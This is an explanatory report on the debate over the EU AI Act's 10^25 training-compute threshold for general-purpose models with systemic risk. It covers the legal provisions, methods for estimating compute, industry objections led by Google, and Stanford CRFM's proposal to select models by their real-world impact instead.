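# Objections to training compute as a test of systemic risk in the EU AI Act, 2023–2024

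## What the AI Act says about training compute, and who objected when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules depend on what people use an AI system for. A few uses are illegal, others, such as screening job applicants, carry heavy duties, and the rest carry few or none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, which one company trains and many others build into their own products. Providers of the most advanced of these models have extra duties, on the ground that such models may pose "systemic risk". The legislators chose to identify these models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, which doesn't depend on how the models are used. If that number exceeds 10^25, the provider has to treat the model as one with systemic risk unless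 it can persuade the European Commission otherwise.

The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations drew some objections before the law was finished and more afterwards. Companies and trade associations argued that a count of operations cannot measure danger. Academics added that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, that it misses improvements made after training, and that providers can get round the threshold. Some critics also complained that nobody had published the reasoning behind the figure. Defenders answered that companies can measure compute, unlike risk, that they know it before the model exists, and that the legislators meant the threshold only as a first filter. Some of the objections apply to a cruder rule than the one the legislators wrote.

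### The rule

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative, so as the best models improve, a model that met it one year may fall short the next without having changed.

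The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread through the chain of companies that build on the model. On a literal reading, a widely used model that caused serious harm would pose no systemic risk if its capabilities were below the frontier. The amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes other definitions in Article 3 but not these.

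*Article 51* of the Commission's edition gives two ways for a model to enter the category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The word "impact" lets the Commission consider a model's reach, which partly fills the gap left by the definition.

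The article mentions training compute only in its second paragraph, as part of the first route. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. This presumption spares the Commission an evaluation, but the party concerned can rebut it. A model below the threshold, such as one at 5 × 10^24, can still be classified as having systemic risk because of its benchmark results or by a decision of the Commission.

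Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the first-route condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company that has budgeted for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows this before training starts. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments that, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, the model presents no systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof. If its arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them and the classification stands. Because the Act defines systemic risk as stemming from high-impact capabilities, the natural argument would be that the model performs well below the frontier despite the large amount of compute used to train it.

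If the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and only with new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

For designations the Commission works from the seven criteria of Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full:

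- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the data set;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as the cost, duration or energy consumption of training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- impact on the internal market through reach, with a presumption of high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
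- the number of registered end users.

Compute is one of seven criteria in Annex XIII, and two of the others concern how many people and firms use the model, which the 10^25 test does not measure. The Annex contains a second numerical presumption, set at 10,000 business users, which has drawn far less attention. It is narrower than the compute presumption because it establishes only the model's reach, and the Commission must still decide whether to classify the model as having systemic risk.

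*Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and 10^25 operations as an initial threshold, to be adjusted for algorithmic improvements and better hardware and supplemented with benchmarks. The count includes activities that enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The recital also says that thresholds "should be strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". Much of the later argument is about whether a count of operations can meet this demanding standard.

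Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" so that they reflect the state of the art. It does this through delegated acts, which change details of a law without a new full legislative procedure. The wording obliges the Commission to act but leaves the timing open. In its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (December 2024), the Commission wrote that a handful of companies were developing models in the systemic-risk category, and that the models in the category might change as the state of the art moved.

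What a provider takes on by entering the category is set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text. On top of the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, the provider must

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models;
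- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large or small values. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training, while the similar abbreviation FLOP/s (operations per second) measures speed. A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25. Companies get there in weeks or months by running many thousands of chips at once.

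Nobody has to tally the steps one at a time. For the most common kind of language model a short formula gives a good estimate, and it goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model multiplies each of its N parameters by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter, or 2N. Training then needs a second pass in the other direction, which works out how to adjust every parameter and costs about twice as much, or 4N. Each training token therefore takes about 6N operations, and a run over T tokens takes

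C ≈ 6 × N × T.

Kaplan and colleagues left out a smaller term that grows with the context window, the number of tokens a model handles at once. They showed that this term matters little as long as the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) is well above one-twelfth of the window.

Meta published both the inputs and the result for Llama 3 405B, so the formula can be tested on that model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens of text with a window of 8,000 tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.79 × 10^25, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. The close match suggests that Meta used much the same approximation, so it is better evidence for the arithmetic than for the formula. At this window size, the term the formula leaves out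 is small for any model wider than a few thousand, as models of this class are.

Llama 3 405B's training compute was nearly four times the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The model crossed that threshold after an estimated 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training. Meta reported that the run took almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, which puts the earlier model near 7.6 × 10^23, far below the threshold.

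The formula assumes a *dense* model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains that the computation lies in large matrix multiplications, and that in a dense model every parameter outside the token-lookup table takes part in them each time. Many recent models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N has to be the number of *active* parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes an estimate for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. With 17 trillion training tokens, that comes to 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the Act's threshold.

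The table compares these models with two older ones and the small Qwen3-8B. The figures for the older models come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and those for Qwen3-8B again come from *ÜberWeb*.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 6% |
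| Trinity Large | 13 billion active | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times |

A smaller model can take more compute to train. Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but training it took about five times as many operations because its developers used 120 times as much text.

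*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* applies the same method to the stages after pre-training. Fine-tuning on example answers takes 6N operations per token for each pass over the data. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores, takes more: one forward pass to generate the text, another through a reference model, and then an ordinary training step. The total is about 10N per token if both models are the same size.

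A provider can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, then correcting for the time they were partly idle. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on estimating compute. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a trade-press account, describes both methods and a tolerance of 30%. An error of that size would not change which side of the threshold Llama 3 405B falls on, but if a provider reports between about 0.8 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side.

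### From the tier proposals to the papers of 2024

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that added duties for "foundation models", the usual term at the time. The question then went to the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the text of a law. In October 2023 the negotiators took up proposals for tiers, with light duties for all such models and heavier ones for the most capable. Training compute was one candidate for the boundary between tiers. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers in the United States to report training runs above 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold the EU later adopted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

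Opposition in Europe peaked in November 2023. Industry associations wrote to the negotiators, asking them to keep to the law's original approach of regulating uses. France, Germany and Italy made a similar case in a joint paper, arguing that the risk lay in applications of AI and proposing that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Neither objection was mainly about a numerical threshold, and the three governments opposed any binding tier for powerful models, wherever its boundary was set.

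They lost that point, at least in form. The deal that negotiators reached on 8 December 2023 kept a two-tier regime and presumed that a model belonged in the upper tier if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Official Journal published the regulation, dated 13 June 2024, on 12 July, according to the copy of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

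Academic papers on the threshold appeared while the Act was awaiting publication. In May 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute as an initial filter but listed many limits. In July, days before the Act was published, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds in their current form would probably fail. By then the threshold had been legislated, and the dispute had moved from whether to have an upper tier to whether the threshold was a sensible way to decide which models belonged in it.

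Article 51 began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The threshold is still 10^25 in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

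## Industry's argument that compute cannot measure risk

In October 2023 the negotiators were considering extra duties for two groups, "very capable foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems at scale". Google responded with a position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), which argued that counting training operations could not identify the risky models. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, put the paper online. Its report *Byte by byte* (2023) discusses the paper alongside other lobbying documents, some of which the group obtained through freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government.

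Companies and trade associations made two demands that autumn, only one of which was about compute. Most of the associations wanted the Act to cover high-risk uses and leave the models alone, which would have made any threshold for models unnecessary. Google preferred that too, but if legislators insisted on an upper tier, it wanted them to choose the models for it by testing their capabilities, and to leave the details of the tests to voluntary codes. Microsoft had already accepted an upper tier, and in a paper of 13 October it asked governments to focus only on "the most capable category of models".

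All of them had a commercial interest in light rules, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't make those arguments wrong. The Future Society, a policy non-profit, expected about ten providers, including Google and Microsoft, to fall into the highest tier, and the associations represented firms that make such models or build on them.

### The demand to regulate only uses

A company can use the same language model to tidy up meeting notes or to rank job applicants, and only the ranking can keep someone from getting a job. The Act already imposes heavy duties on systems that rank applicants. On this view, further duties on the model itself would burden the harmless use without making the harmful one safer.

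Bitkom and Numeum, the leading digital associations of Germany and France, wrote in their joint letter *Artificial Intelligence Act in the Trilogue Negotiations* (2023) that "a risk only arises in a specific use case". CCIA Europe, which represents computer and communications companies, led 15 associations in asking for rules only on high-risk applications, such as those in healthcare or critical infrastructure. The European Round Table for Industry (2023), a forum of 60 chief executives and chairs, told the Commission that stricter duties for foundation models would regulate a technology instead of "the actual risk of the application". Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November that the German and French industry associations BDI and MEDEF had also written to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach.

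Thirty-three industry representatives signed DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (23 November 2023), which warned that a firm of 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market. The figure comes from the study behind the Commission's original proposal, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It is therefore an estimate of the cost of the use-based rules, which the signatories wanted to keep.

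Two more statements followed in late November. Six associations of software and internet companies signed BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), and the German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 smaller firms and start-ups, issued its own. These texts contain little about compute, as the table shows.

| Document | On training compute | On a separate tier for the most capable models |
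|---|---|---|
| Google, October | Names FLOPs and calls them unsuitable for determining risk | Would accept one if tests of performance define it |
| Bitkom and Numeum, October | No mention | Reject rules on foundation models as such |
| DigitalEurope, 23 November | No mention, but "very capable" and "high-impact" "cannot be measured" | Opposes it and supports transparency duties only |
| European Round Table for Industry, 24 November | No mention | Opposes stricter duties, but wants developers obliged to share information |
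| BSA and others, 27 November | No mention; any technical measure should rest on scientific consensus | Object to criteria "not clearly linked" to risk |
| German AI Association, 30 November | Names FLOPs and calls tiers that rely on them impractical and inflexible | Critical of it for want of clear, durable criteria; accepts minimum duties for a defined set of developers |

Of the associations, only the German AI Association mentioned training compute, the measure that legislators adopted a week later, and it did so in one sentence. The demand to regulate uses applies equally to a tier defined by benchmarks, number of users or any other property of a model. So the November letters are good evidence that European industry didn't want an upper tier, but weak evidence that it had a worked-out objection to compute.

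Mistral AI, the French start-up that critics of the draft often cited as the company Europe stood to lose, argued that application developers should be responsible for safety. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), its co-founder Arthur Mensch describes Mistral's models as "middleware", comparable to a programming language. Six weeks later he wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. He added that nobody regulates the C programming language, although people can write malware in it.

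The comparison fails because the C language provides only a notation, and writing malware in it still takes a programmer's skill. A capable model can supply some of that skill to a person who lacks it, and the model's developer can make it more or less likely to do so.

Mistral's allies objected just as broadly. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral from its founding, wrote that the draft would in effect prohibit European language models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper on 18 November, as reported in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Even the code of conduct the paper proposed would have carried sanctions only after systematic breaches, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mensch later softened his position, saying in 2025 that the Act had been premature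 but was "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi, 2025). By then the French government, which had earlier wanted no threshold, was asking for an updated one, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025).

Critics of the uses-only position objected on legal and economic grounds. EU product-safety law works from a product's intended purpose, but *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that a closed list of risky uses is "too static" for a foundation model because such a model has countless purposes, many of them unforeseen by its developer. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, called it "myopic" to place every burden on the firms that build applications, because the model's provider often has the bargaining power to shape the contract. The Centre for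 Future Generations, a think tank, added that government rules would then fall mainly on everyday uses and smaller businesses, while the few large companies that develop the models regulated themselves.

Industry groups partly conceded the economic point. The European Round Table for Industry wanted model providers to be required to share information on their data, parameters and evaluation tests with the firms that build on their models. The German AI Association noted that a firm using a model for a high-risk purpose without adequate documentation faces a liability it cannot manage. The remaining dispute was whether a developer's duties should end with informing its customers or also include testing the model and making it safer.

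Some harms involve no regulated use, and the uses-only position has no good answer to them. If someone asks a general chatbot for help breaking into a company's network, no high-risk duties apply, because no firm has put the model into a medical device or a hiring system. Whether the chatbot helps depends on what its developer did. Rules about uses also wouldn't stop anyone from stealing the model. If these harms are serious enough to need a law, the law has to cover some models directly, and legislators need a way to decide which ones. Google's paper next addresses how to make that choice.

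### Google's case against counting operations

Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced foundation models, but the published paper is less sweeping. In it, Google asked them to reject the tier for "general purpose AI systems at scale", partly because it believed that risk cannot be judged from the number of users. For the most capable models, Google preferred a code of practice, but it also described a tier it could accept, based on capabilities "assessed through output-evaluations".

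Industry first argued that training compute is an input to a model, whereas harm comes from what the model writes or does. Google saw "no direct link" between the two.

Google accepted that more compute was associated with more capable models "as of now", but only if the architecture (the way a model arranges its calculations), the training algorithm (the procedure that adjusts its parameters) and the dataset are "all held constant". Developers keep improving all three, and an improvement in any of them can give better performance from fewer operations. Google cited the small models LLaMA and Mistral 7B, which had performed surprisingly well for their size, and models trained on the behaviour of larger ones. It also cited LoRA, a less apt example because LoRA uses little compute to adapt an existing model but does not reduce the compute needed for the original training run.

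Google called it a misconception that operations "linearly reflect performance", but the Act's threshold doesn't depend on a linear relationship. It requires only that models above it are usually more capable than models below it. Suppose one developer's better data and algorithms let it reach a given performance with a third of the usual compute. Its model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations would then match an ordinary model trained with 1.2 × 10^25, and the threshold of 10^25 would wrongly separate them. But a model the same developer trained with 10^23 operations would still be far less capable than either. Google's objection is therefore strong for models close to the threshold and weak for models trained with a hundredth of the compute, unless efficiency gains accumulate enough to make up that difference too.

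### Two models with the same compute

Google compared two imaginary models trained with the same number of operations. The developers of one check its data for errors and bias, test it continuously for safety and keep evaluating it after release. The other gets no comparable scrutiny. Google argued that the first model is safer, so a count of operations doesn't "reliably predict the risk level of a model".

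The claim about measurement is right, because nobody could tell from a figure of 3 × 10^25 how much risk remains after a developer has done its safety work. But the Act uses the figure to decide which providers have extra duties, not to measure the remaining risk. A provider whose model passes 10^25 has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. If both models in Google's example are above the threshold, the law requires the careless developer to start doing much of what the careful one already does. Similarly, a rule might require yearly brake inspections for lorries above a certain weight. Lorries of equal weight can have very different brakes, which is why they need inspecting, but weight can still be used to decide which lorries to inspect.

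A trigger that took safety work into account would also have problems. A provider would have to evaluate its model to find out whether the law required an evaluation. If the model passed because of its safeguards, the provider would be exempt from the duties that keep those safeguards working, such as tracking incidents. Safeguards can also be removed. Google itself warned that some ways of releasing a model may allow "the removal of built-in safety filters". Anyone who can download a model's parameters can retrain it, so a model that passed at release might be dangerous a week later.

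The example does show a drawback, since the careful developer and the careless one face the same duties and the careful one gets no credit for work it did voluntarily. Article 52 allows a provider to argue that its model presents no systemic risk, but the Act ties that risk to capabilities, so the provider of a very capable model with excellent safeguards has no obvious way to avoid the duties. For a company like Google, which said it already did much of this testing, the extra burden would be mostly documentation and outside supervision. Whether that burden is worthwhile depends on how far one trusts companies to keep up voluntary work, and the example gives no evidence on that.

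To discredit compute as a trigger, Google needed to show either two models with equal compute but very unequal abilities before any safety work, or a dangerous model well below the threshold. It did assert that such small models could exist, writing that dangerous capabilities are "likely entirely disconnected from size". This is hard to reconcile with the association between scale and capabilities that it had accepted a few paragraphs earlier, and LLaMA and Mistral 7B were examples only of good models, not dangerous ones.

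Google also had in mind a second small-model risk, that a weak model can do damage if someone uses it in a sensitive area or with bad intentions. This is true, and the Act's rules on high-risk uses are meant to address it where the use is on the list. The upper tier exists for risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, so the threshold does not need to cover a mediocre model used to reject loan applications.

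To catch small models with dangerous abilities, the Act relies on the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold, which works only if the Commission knows about them. Days after the deal, an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) argued that the Act should have required adversarial testing, or red teaming, and protective safety layers for all foundation models. Google shared the worry about small models but proposed testing for "materially new capabilities" compared with the state of the art, which would have missed a small model with a dangerous ability that larger models already had.

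### Performance tests as the alternative

Google proposed testing models the way regulators crash-test cars, instead of "assessing details of their production". It reasoned that the most capable models do much better than others over a wide range of tasks, so the law should test for that. This has a clear advantage over counting operations, because a test picks up the effects of better data, a better algorithm or copying from a larger model, which the count misses. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations that performs as well as one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 would be classified the same way.

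In the car comparison, a crash test shows how safe a car is, but the legislators first needed to know which models should undergo the demanding tests. If testing is also the way to choose, somebody has to run a preliminary test on every candidate. Some broad testing already existed. Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, a set of proposed amendments from a maker of freely available models, mentions a public leaderboard that tracked results for more than 1,200 open models. Such leaderboards use quick, standard questions, which give a rough idea of general ability. Tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon need specialists and take much longer.

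Critics replied that the tests weren't ready for legal use in 2023, and Google had already admitted most of this. It wrote that benchmarks and evaluations were "still very nascent" and not commonly defined. It was certain that any indicators legislators had written into the law at the start would already have gone out of date. On red teaming, it said the industry had not agreed how much access testers should get or which weaknesses they should look for, and that there were doubts about finding enough qualified people. Google used these gaps to argue against compulsory outside testing. But they are an equally strong objection to its plan to classify models by test results, since a provider facing heavy legal duties would challenge the test on every weakness.

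Google also conceded that capabilities, which performance tests try to measure, "remain different from risk or impact on fundamental rights". The objection that compute doesn't measure risk therefore applies to performance too, though less strongly, because performance is closer to what a model can do in the world. The choice was between two proxies, and the one Google preferred was more accurate but less established.

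Because the tests were immature, it proposed keeping them out of the law. The Act would state the aim, and voluntary codes, drawn up with industry and experts, would define the evaluations "to determine which models are in scope". A code can reasonably set out how a company should test for a known danger, but it is a poor way to decide who has to comply, because the companies with the most to lose from a strict definition would help write it. Stability AI also wanted capability criteria, but proposed that a public authority set them, which avoids this conflict of interest.

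The legislators adopted a version of both ideas. The Act allows benchmarks to be used to establish that a model has high-impact capabilities, and it presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A code of practice covers how providers comply, but not who has to. Even so, companies have fought over the code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology firms of working to weaken it and of enjoying "structural advantages" from early on. The accusation comes from opponents, but one would expect the same difficulty if the code had also defined the systemic-risk tier.

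By 2025 at least one large company accepted compute for the time being. When the Commission consulted on its guidelines, it asked whether training compute was the best available metric of a model's generality and capabilities. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that evaluations are the best metric, but that benchmarks lack legal certainty because models quickly reach the top scores, new tests replace old ones and nobody has standardised the method. The company therefore supported compute as an "imperfect quantitative proxy indicator for now", with evaluations as an optional alternative, while asking for a higher threshold. The paper does not name the company, but Microsoft probably filed it, because the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026) lists the paper in an extract with the same time stamp, to the second, as Microsoft's entry in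 Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

The paper also shows how hard it is to turn scores into a legal test. A draft of the code of practice exempted the provider of a modified model from repeating the safety work if, among other conditions, the new version scored no higher than the original on any leading benchmark of general capability. The company wanted "a majority of relevant categories" to be enough, and suggested six: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long texts, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Under a majority rule, a modified model could improve sharply in autonomy and software engineering, the two abilities that matter most for an automated cyberattack, and still count as no more capable if it stayed level in the other four. Under the draft's stricter rule, a provider would lose its exemption over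 a trivial gain on one benchmark.

In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Lambert calls the evaluation of leading models "harder than it ever has been". When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, he notes, the differences in their headline scores were too small to help anyone choose between them. People found out what separated the two by using them. The Act sets regulators the easier task of telling the leading group from the rest, and benchmarks too coarse to rank the leaders may still be good enough for that.

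## The proposal to single out models by their impact on society

Google wanted the law to rely on tests of what models can do and to disregard compute and user numbers. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford CRFM, gave more weight to user numbers and other signs of real-world use than to tests or compute. In *Drawing Lines*, a post of 18 November 2023, he argued that the heaviest duties should fall on the models that affect society most, whatever they cost to train. On 1 December he and four colleagues, among them the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, turned the idea into a proposal for the AI Act.

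### Four possible bases for a higher tier

Bommasani compared four criteria a law could use: the developer's identity, the resources used to build the model, its evaluation scores, and its effect once people use it. He judged each by whether it matches the reason for closer scrutiny and whether a government could apply it in practice.

He rejected the developer's size outright as a criterion. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups, yet they built some of the most influential models in the world. A large company that trains a narrow model for a small part of its business could be placed in the upper tier just because it has many employees.

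Compute was the most popular of the resource measures in 2023. Bommasani granted that developers can measure it and know it in advance, but he warned against relying on it alone, mainly because nobody had shown that it predicts effects on society. He called evaluations promising but immature. His judgement of evaluations carries some weight because his research centre had designed HELM, a well-known benchmark for language models, and had an interest in governments using such tests.

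He ranked demonstrated impact first because he thought it was the reason to regulate at all. The AI Act grew out of product-safety law, which concerns products as the public encounters them, so he found it natural to look at how many people a model affects and how. On this view, compute and test scores are only indirect estimates of an effect that a regulator could observe directly.

Bommasani treated impact and harm as almost the same thing, which weakens the argument. If 50 million people use a model to correct their spelling, its impact is large but it may do little harm. The number of users is therefore a proxy for harm, as training compute is, though a closer one.

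### The Digital Services Act's 45 million users

Bommasani's example was the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services such as social networks and marketplaces. It reserves its strictest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the Commission to adjust the figure if the population changes by at least 5%.

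Regulators can apply a test based on user numbers without estimating how dangerous a service is. According to the European Commission's *DSA* page, platforms and search engines of every size had to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023 and must update them at least every six months. Within ten weeks the Commission had used those figures to designate 17 platforms and two search engines (Lacourt 2023, *DSA*). The designated companies then had to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, much as the AI Act would later require for models.

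This test is difficult to copy because most people use language models through products made by companies other than the model's developer. Bommasani's examples were the language-learning app Duolingo and the bank Morgan Stanley, which both used OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2023 no authority had a list of such products, and most model developers did not publish what they knew about them.

### What the Stanford group wanted to count

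The December proposal by Stanford CRFM listed seven quantities that could stand in for impact and explained where the figures might come from.

| Quantity | Source of the figure |
|---|---|
| Customers who pay for the model | The model's provider already knows it |
| High-risk systems that use the model | The EU database, if providers of those systems name the model |
| Users of those high-risk systems | The EU database, on the same condition |
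| High-risk areas in which those systems operate | The EU database, on the same condition |
| Applications of any kind that use the model | Cooperation between providers and distributors, or market surveillance |
| Users of all those applications | Cooperation or market surveillance |
| Queries sent to the model | Cooperation or market surveillance |

In June 2023 the Parliament proposed that providers register both high-risk systems and foundation models in an EU database. The Stanford group wanted to make a small addition to this plan by requiring the provider of each high-risk system to declare which foundation models the system depends on.

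One firm might register a tool that ranks job applicants and another a credit-scoring tool, both naming GPT-4 as the underlying model. An official could then sort the database by model and find that GPT-4 supports two high-risk systems in two of the Act's eight high-risk areas. OpenAI wouldn't have to report anything. The method would also work for a model that anyone can download, whose developer can't see who uses it. The group compared this with scientific citations. An author can't see who uses a paper, but Google Scholar counts the later papers that cite it.

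The declaration would give the number of systems and areas, but the form would need another entry for the number of users. Bommasani also conceded that the method leaves out every product that isn't high-risk.

The group did not propose a number for the threshold, because too little was publicly known about how existing models were used. It wanted the law to establish the principle of demonstrated impact and the AI Office to set the threshold and change it quickly. It advised caution about leaving the choice to standards bodies, which a few companies might dominate. Providers of models above the threshold would have to test them adversarially, allow outside audits, secure their systems and report harmful incidents. As a fallback, the group suggested that the law could mention other measures in case impact could not be measured well enough when the Act came into force, around 2025 or 2026.

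The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, proposed a similar test for a different reason. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published just before the negotiating round of 6 December, its president, Oliver Grün, demanded that the law regulate base models only "if they dominate the market". The Alliance feared that dominant providers would otherwise push the cost of compliance onto the small firms that build on their models. It wanted those providers to undergo third-party assessment and start-ups that develop new models to be left alone.

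To define dominance, the Alliance suggested thresholds for computing power, end users and business users, following the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. It called the three "complementary" without explaining whether a model had to pass all of them or only one. If one were enough, a model trained with a lot of computing power would be in the upper tier even if it had no customers and so was not dominant. If all three were required, a popular model trained with little computing power would be left out.

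### Three models ranked by compute and by impact

Bommasani's post mentions three models that rank differently depending on the measure. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Gopher, a language model that DeepMind developed but did not release to the public, has 280 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (T), so the formula 6 × N × T gives about 5 × 10^23 operations. Stable Diffusion is an image generator that anyone can download. Image models need much less compute, and outside estimates for this one are around 5 × 10^22 operations.

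| Model | Training compute | Rank by compute | Use by late 2023 | Rank by impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 | Many commercial applications | 1 or 2 |
| Gopher | 5 × 10^23 | 2 | No public use | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion | 5 × 10^22 | 3 | Wide public use, including for pornographic images | 1 or 2 |

Of GPT-4, Chinchilla, GPT-3, Gopher and Stable Diffusion, only GPT-4 exceeds a threshold of 10^25 operations. Lowering the threshold enough to include Stable Diffusion would bring in the other three as well, although Gopher had no effect on the public. An impact test would include GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion, which people were using, and leave out Gopher, which they weren't.

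Whether GPT-4 or Stable Diffusion ranks higher depends on which of the seven quantities the regulator picks. GPT-4 ranks higher by number of paying customers, since people can run Stable Diffusion on their own computers for free. It also ranks higher by number of high-risk systems, where Stable Diffusion may score close to zero because an image generator is of little use for ranking applicants or scoring credit. The people who made pornographic images with Stable Diffusion weren't running a high-risk system and would have had nothing to register. The number of high-risk systems is the quantity the EU could count most easily, but it would probably have missed this case, one of the best examples in favour of the proposal.

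Ranking Gopher last makes sense only as long as it stays in the laboratory. An unreleased model with dangerous abilities can still do damage if someone steals it or its developer uses it carelessly, and the number of users doesn't reflect either risk.

### Duties that come after release

A model has no users until its developer releases it. Bommasani acknowledged that an impact test therefore makes it harder to intervene during development, which he considered a very important opportunity to change how a model behaves. Providers would also have trouble predicting whether the duties would apply to them. In response, he proposed a buffer period between crossing the threshold and having to comply.

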